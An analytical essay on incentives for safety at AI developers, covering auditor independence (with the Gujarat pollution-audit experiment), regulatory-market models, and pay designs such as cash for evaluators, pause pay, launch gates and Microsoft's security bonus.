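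A developer that supports safety laws can still seek a weaker one. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill in 2026, according to Wiblin, a podcast host who criticised it. Under the draft, only the commerce secretary could seek an order to halt a model's training, and only one federal court could grant it. The secretary would have to prove an imminent risk and show that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days. States could no longer require developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents.

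Wiblin acknowledges that Anthropic had a reason to limit the federal government's discretion, since parts of the Trump administration were hostile to the company. That hostility explains the strict conditions on federal orders better than it explains the limits on states. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause, and Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

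### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois is the first state to require outside safety audits. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to an alert from the law firm Akerman, auditors will check whether developers follow their own stated protocols. An auditor could therefore approve a company that follows a weak plan.

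Auditors also have a financial reason to avoid criticising the developers that pay them. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer that renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report and 60% of the time after a critical one. A critical report then costs the auditor an average of $600,000 in the following year alone.

The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and each chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years. A random draw decided which auditor visited each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat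 fee. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful in the new one, so the difference did not come from choosing more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reduction came mainly from the worst polluters.

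The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements. The experiment also depended on a legal limit and an instrument that a second engineer could use to repeat the reading. AI auditors have neither for most serious risks. But auditors paid by plants misreported even smoke, which is easy to check, and auditors paid by AI developers can misreport more easily because their findings are harder to check.

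### Regulators who lose their pay

An independent auditor has one less reason to be lenient with the developer, but independence doesn't give it a reason to work hard. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this problem in a model of regulatory markets, where the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one. Regulators choose whether to invest in good tests, and companies see that choice before deciding whether to be safe.

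In the main version of the model, good tests cost a regulator 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor tests cost nothing and never catch one. The government can pay a regulator 1.2 units for each company. The table shows the regulator's profit, assuming companies behave safely only if they face good tests.

| What the government pays for | Good tests, so companies are safe | Poor tests, so companies are unsafe |
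|---|---|---|
| Being a regulator, whatever happens | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Being a regulator, unless it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment rewards poor tests. A bounty fails because good tests deter the unsafe behaviour the regulator is paid to find. Once companies behave safely, the regulator earns no bounty and stops investing in good tests, and companies become unsafe again. Only the third scheme, which Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, makes good tests the better choice for the regulator. The payment must be larger than the extra cost of good tests, and larger still if poor tests also catch some unsafe companies.

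The scheme depends on the government finding the unsafe companies that a regulator missed. That is hard when serious accidents are rare. If the government never finds them, the third row of the table becomes the same as the first. The model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by copying successful competitors, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Tests can also be too strict, which slows companies down even where the risks are low.

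Current rules come closest to the arrangements that performed badly in Gujarat and in the model.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | Who pays | Penalty for missing a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | No audit required | – | – |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Not tied to the auditor's fee |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Not tied to the evaluator's fee |
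| White House Accord | Developer | Not specified | None specified |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central fund | Lower pay for inaccurate readings, in the second year |

The European Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, in which case the developer would not choose the evaluator. METR avoids part of the problem by not taking payment from developers for its evaluations. But it still needs their permission for further access, which is valuable to METR because its purpose is to study the newest models. Goodfire's position is more awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

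### Telling real change from paperwork

A developer can publish a framework, sign an accord or complete an audit without changing what it does. As with launches, decisions that require the developer to give something up are better evidence of real change. Examples would be rehiring an auditor that had published a serious criticism, or classing a model as dangerous before outsiders complained rather than afterwards.

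Changes to frameworks are easier to follow because they are public. If developers usually loosen a requirement in the months before a model would trigger it, and seldom at other times, the requirement was probably not affecting their work. Incident reports can help too, although their number also depends on how hard a developer looks for incidents. Illinois will require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

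By November 2026 California's law had been in force for less than 11 months, the EU's power to fine developers for less than four, and the White House Accord for less than two. Audits in Illinois will not begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Behn and colleagues needed five years of loan records to show that German banks had understated their risks.

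## Designs for rewarding safety at AI developers

Illinois will require AI developers to pay for an audit, but no state sets rules for how they pay the people whose work is audited. Developers could change those rewards themselves. The table lists seven ways to do so, each with the closest example already in use.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Closest known use |
|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of equity for risk evaluators | A warning lowers the evaluator's own wealth | Trustees of Anthropic's trust |
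| Protected pay during a pause | Staff leave for rivals that keep going | None known |
| Launch gate | Strong launch results offset poor safety | OpenAI's release rules since 2025, though not its pay |
| Equity that staff lose after an incident | Harm appears after an award has vested | Malus at banks |
| Rewards for reporting problems | Staff keep quiet about faults | Bounties for outside researchers |
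| Review from outside the product line | Nobody can count careful work | Microsoft's board, for security |
| Separate reporting line to the board | Managers hold back bad news | Risk officers at some banks |

### Cash for people who judge risk

An evaluator who holds shares in the developer loses money if a critical report lowers the share price. The developer can prevent this by paying evaluators the same amount in cash instead of shares, so that their pay doesn't depend on the verdict. This doesn't require the developer to measure safety.

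Replacing equity with cash would raise a company's cash spending. If 1,000 researchers each earn $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in equity, paying them entirely in cash would take another $600 million a year. For 50 evaluators on the same pay, it would take another $30 million a year.

The company also has to decide who counts as an evaluator. The people who run the tests are an obvious choice, but the executives who act on the results hold far more equity, and an engineer may notice a fault first. Some supporters would prefer to pay all technical and policy staff in cash so that many people could judge the evidence without a stake in the outcome, but this would bring back most of the cost.

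Even people who favour paying evaluators in cash see some advantages in equity. A warning is more convincing when it costs the evaluator money, as it can when it lowers the value of their shares. Engineers may also be less likely to see evaluators as rivals if they are paid like everyone else, and so may accept an expensive verdict from them more readily.

In an invented example, evaluators with equity report 50 of every 100 models with a serious fault, and those paid in cash report 90. For every 100 sound models, the first group raises 2 false alarms and the second raises 10. A warning from an evaluator with equity is then 25 times as likely for a faulty model as for a sound one, compared with 9 times for an evaluator paid in cash. Managers therefore have more reason to believe the evaluators with equity, but those evaluators leave half of the faulty models unreported.

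Cash is therefore the better choice if evaluators are keeping quiet, and equity may be better if managers are ignoring them. A company that has agreed in advance how to respond to a bad result has less need for a costly signal. But few companies can plan for every result, so evaluators will still have to persuade people.

A developer could also undermine cash pay by offering evaluators a later job that comes with shares, or by letting them keep the shares they already have, though it could buy those back. Cash pay would also make it harder to move people between evaluation and research, because each move would change how the company pays them.

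### Pay during a pause

A pause in training affects the people who train models even more than those who test them. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* describes how this could stop a developer from pausing. Capability researchers would face months of stress and might lose their jobs. Together they could threaten to join a rival, as most of OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, so executives who expect this have a reason never to pause. If the researchers did leave, they would take their knowledge to a company that was still training.

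The article proposes giving staff plenty of warning before a pause in capability work, perhaps through an internal prediction market on whether one will happen. It also suggests an up-to-date plan for reassigning people, and paid time off, possibly for several years. Readers of the article added that each employee could have a "pause role", such as a safety project to join, and that companies should pay mainly in money that keeps its value if capability work stops. Reassignment may be easier than it sounds, because staff who maintain servers or clean data could carry on much as before, and mainly the researchers would need new projects.

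A developer that still pays in shares could promise to make up any loss. If a pause cuts the share price by 30%, an employee who was due 1,000 shares needs about 1,430 to receive the same value. For 1,000 employees who were each due $1 million in shares that year, the developer would have to pay $300 million in cash or issue more shares at the lower price. It could save money by covering only the staff whose work has stopped.

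To protect everyone's pay, executives might call an ordinary slump a pause, so a board committee or an outsider should decide when the promise applies. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a poor test of these ideas because it lasted less than two months and the company kept selling its existing models.

### A gate instead of a weight

Many bonus plans combine several results into one score. In the table, safety counts for 20% of the score and launch results for 80%. The last column adds a gate, so a team that scores below 60 on safety gets no bonus.

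| Team | Safety | Launch | Weighted score | Weighted score with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 61 | 90 | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| D | 95 | 75 | 79 | 79 |

Without the gate, team A beats teams B and D despite doing nothing for safety, because one extra point on launch makes up for four lost points on safety.

Raising the weight on safety helps only up to a point. B beats A once safety counts for more than 30%, but a team that scored 40 on safety and 100 on launch would still beat B until the weight reached 50%. Under any weight below 100%, a good enough launch can make up for some neglect of safety. A gate prevents this when safety falls below a set level.

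Teams that pass the gate face the old trade-off again. Team C barely passes and gets the highest score, so teams have a reason to aim just above the gate. In Gujarat, many false pollution readings were just inside the legal limit for the same reason.

Teams can also exploit random error by repeating a test. If the error in the safety score has a standard deviation of 5 points, a team whose true level is 55 has a 16% chance of reaching 60 in one test and about a 40% chance of reaching it at least once in three. The company can prevent this by averaging all the results.

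Requiring a model to pass a safety check before release has much of the same effect as making bonuses depend on safety, because a team can't earn a launch bonus for a model it isn't allowed to launch. But the people who decide whether the model has passed must not earn that bonus.

### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and other developers through its cloud service, made security a factor in its executives' pay. In July 2023 it disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into the email accounts of American officials, and in January 2024 it reported an attack by a Russian group. A federal review board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024).

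Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans and milestones (Bell, 2024, *Security above all else*). CFO Dive reported that a Microsoft spokesperson declined to give details. The company also made security part of ordinary employees' performance reviews.

Many of the goals Bell listed are easy to check, such as protecting every user account with phishing-resistant login and keeping all security logs for at least two years. The board's assessment was much looser. Microsoft reports in its 2025 filing for shareholders that security made up 10% of the annual cash bonus of its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and that the board rated him at 140% of target, out of a maximum of 200%.

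To justify the rating, the board cited a security programme with the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, progress in all six of the programme's areas, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Most of the board's reasons describe effort or good relations with governments. They don't include the number of milestones met or breaches.

Nadella's target bonus was $7.5 million, so the security part was worth $750,000 at target and $1.05 million at the rating he received. If the board had rated him zero for security, the formula would still have given him $8.5 million, 13% more than his target.

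His target stock award was far larger, at $50 million, and none of it depended on security. Microsoft based it on revenue growth in cloud computing, consumer services and Xbox, then adjusted it for how shareholders' returns compared with those at other large companies. That adjustment alone could change the award to anywhere from 75% to 150% of its size, a range of $37.5 million at target, compared with $1.5 million for the full range of the security rating.

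The board had already used its discretion to impose a larger penalty than the 2025 formula could. GeekWire's *Satya Nadella’s pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars* (2025) reports that Nadella received a cash bonus of $5.2 million in 2024 after he asked for a reduction because of the security failures. The reduction was worth more than $5 million. Under the 2025 formula, the worst possible security rating would have reduced his target bonus by $750,000.

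His total pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, which Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes to weaker Xbox revenue. His cash bonus rose to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*

The public evidence can't show whether linking pay to security made Microsoft more secure. The security programme began in November 2023, and Microsoft had already removed 730,000 outdated or substandard applications by the time it announced the pay change six months later. The review board, Congress and customers were pressing for the same improvements. Microsoft also announced the change for its whole senior leadership team at once, which left no comparison group.

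Breaches are also hard to interpret, because they depend on attackers as well as on Microsoft. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in the company's SharePoint software to break into hundreds of organisations. The attacks might have been worse without the bonus. They also came just after the financial year the board was rating, although the flaws were older.

No AI developer is publicly known to make pay conditional on safety. Even Microsoft's board, in explaining its pay decisions, lists responsible AI only as one item under "culture", which also covers sustainability and legal compliance.

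### Equity that staff lose after an incident

A developer could hold back part of an equity award for five years and cancel it if a serious incident occurs. As with deferred bankers' bonuses, this helps only if faults appear within those five years. One advantage over ordinary shares is that the company can define an incident by the harm to outsiders, even if that harm barely affects the share price.

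The amount held back would have to be large. If precautions cut the yearly chance of an incident from 2% to 1%, the chance over five years falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. An executive with $10 million held back then gains about $470,000 on average from the precautions. But if the precautions delay a launch and lower the value of the executive's $100 million of ordinary shares by 2%, the executive loses $2 million. To offset that loss, the company would have to hold back about $42 million, leaving aside what an incident would do to the share price.

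Most employees would bear the risk but have little influence over whether a serious incident happens. The arrangement is suited to the few people who decide on releases.

It also gives those people a reason to hide incidents or to argue that they weren't serious. The company could cancel 20% of the award after an incident that staff report promptly, and all of it after one they conceal. Staff would then gain from concealing an incident only if the chance of discovery were below 20%, so the rule works better when the company has good monitoring. An outside body could decide what counts as serious.

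The grounds for cancelling pay also matter. Microsoft can recover executives' pay after misconduct or if it has to restate its accounts. A breach caused by ordinary carelessness might meet neither condition.

### Rewards for reporting problems

OpenAI has paid outside researchers for reports of security flaws since 2023. In 2025 Anthropic offered them up to $25,000 for a general method of getting past its safeguards. A developer could offer similar rewards to its own staff, but the amounts would have to be much larger to outweigh the risk of dismissal. For an employee with a lot of unvested equity, that risk could have an expected cost of $100,000. Protecting the employee's equity after a dismissal could be cheaper than paying such a reward.

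Rewarding people for reporting faults attracts trivial reports, and an engineer could leave a fault in a model for a friend to report. Paying according to severity discourages trivial reports, and excluding reports about a team's own work discourages obvious collusion. But then the people who know a model best earn nothing for reporting its faults.

A more extreme idea is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then give them a huge prize. Few people without savings could afford to take the job, and anyone who supported evaluators while they waited would gain influence over them. Evaluators would also go unpaid when their warnings led the developer to fix a fault, because the accident would never happen. It makes more sense to pay them once an independent tester has reproduced the fault.

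Governments can also pay people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. If California paid the same share of a fine under SB 53, an employee would get at most $300,000 for each violation.

### Outside reviewers and a line to the board

A supervisor with a launch date to meet may not welcome bad news, so the developer could let people from another division, or from outside the company, decide part of an employee's rating. These reviewers might examine several of the employee's past decisions and ask whether the employee looked for evidence against a launch.

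When rewards depend on reviews of safety decisions, staff may write memos to impress the reviewers, so reviewers should pick at random which decisions to assess. Reviewers from elsewhere in the company may trade favours, and reviewers from outside it may not understand the work.

Another risk is that the ratings are too generous. All five Microsoft executives in the 2025 filing scored at least 140% of target on the part of the bonus that depended on judgement. If everyone scores well, the ratings give no one much reason to be more careful.

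A separate reporting line lets the head of risk evaluation take a bad result straight to the board. This works only if the board also sets that person's pay and has the sole power to dismiss them. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the financial crisis than banks where that officer reported to the chief executive. This may be because cautious banks were more likely to have the officer report to the board.

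Microsoft's arrangement is weaker because the executives whose bonuses depend on security hear bad news before the board does. Its deputy security chiefs report to senior leaders, who review progress every week, while the board reviews it every quarter.

Even if evaluators report separately to the board, executives could undermine their work by giving them too little computing power or showing them a model too late. A board that meets four times a year also can't rule on a launch planned for the following week unless the head of evaluation can call a meeting.

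### Could safety bonuses weaken conviction?

Some employees join AI developers because they worry about the technology. Paying them for safety, say $10,000 for each warning, could make that concern look like self-interest to their colleagues. A researcher who would once have spoken up without pay may also start to weigh the $10,000 against the trouble a warning causes. Parents in Haifa seem to have made a similar calculation after day-care centres began to fine them for picking up their children late.

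This is a good argument against small bonuses for raising concerns, but it is weaker against the other designs, because staff at most AI developers already have a financial interest in launches through their shares. Cash pay for evaluators removes that interest without attaching a payment to safety. Protected pay reduces the money staff lose in a pause, and a gate stops good launch results from making up for neglected safety work. All three follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the rewards that compete with work nobody can measure.

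Bonuses for fixing faults quickly or building robust safeguards are less likely to weaken staff's moral conviction than bonuses for raising warnings, since few people fix software faults purely on principle. But these bonuses must be based on good measures of the work, or staff will game them.

### Competition between companies

A reader of *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that better incentives for employees would not make a pause succeed. The developer would spend billions on staff who weren't improving its models while its rivals caught up. Keeping those staff away from rivals would help only until tens of thousands of others had learned the same skills, or until AI could do the research itself. Governments might also continue developing AI for military reasons, as they did with nuclear weapons. Another participant in the discussion thinks a government with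 a slight lead might prefer an enforceable pause that preserved it.

The objection is convincing for a long pause by one company. Suppose an accident would halve the company's value, and competition raises the cost of a delay from 2% of that value to 10%. Shareholders then gain from the delay only if the tests run during it cut the risk of an accident by more than 20 percentage points, instead of 4. Changing an evaluator's pay doesn't affect either threshold.

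Many decisions involve much shorter delays. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. When an evaluator asks for three more weeks of tests, the financial interests of a few people could decide whether the tests go ahead. The article also recommends that companies jointly commit to pausing. Such commitments depend on accurate warnings, which a company is more likely to get from evaluators who don't lose money by giving them.

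Competition is also a poor excuse for leaving evaluators' pay as it is. Paying 50 of them in cash would cost an extra $30 million a year, about four hours' revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.
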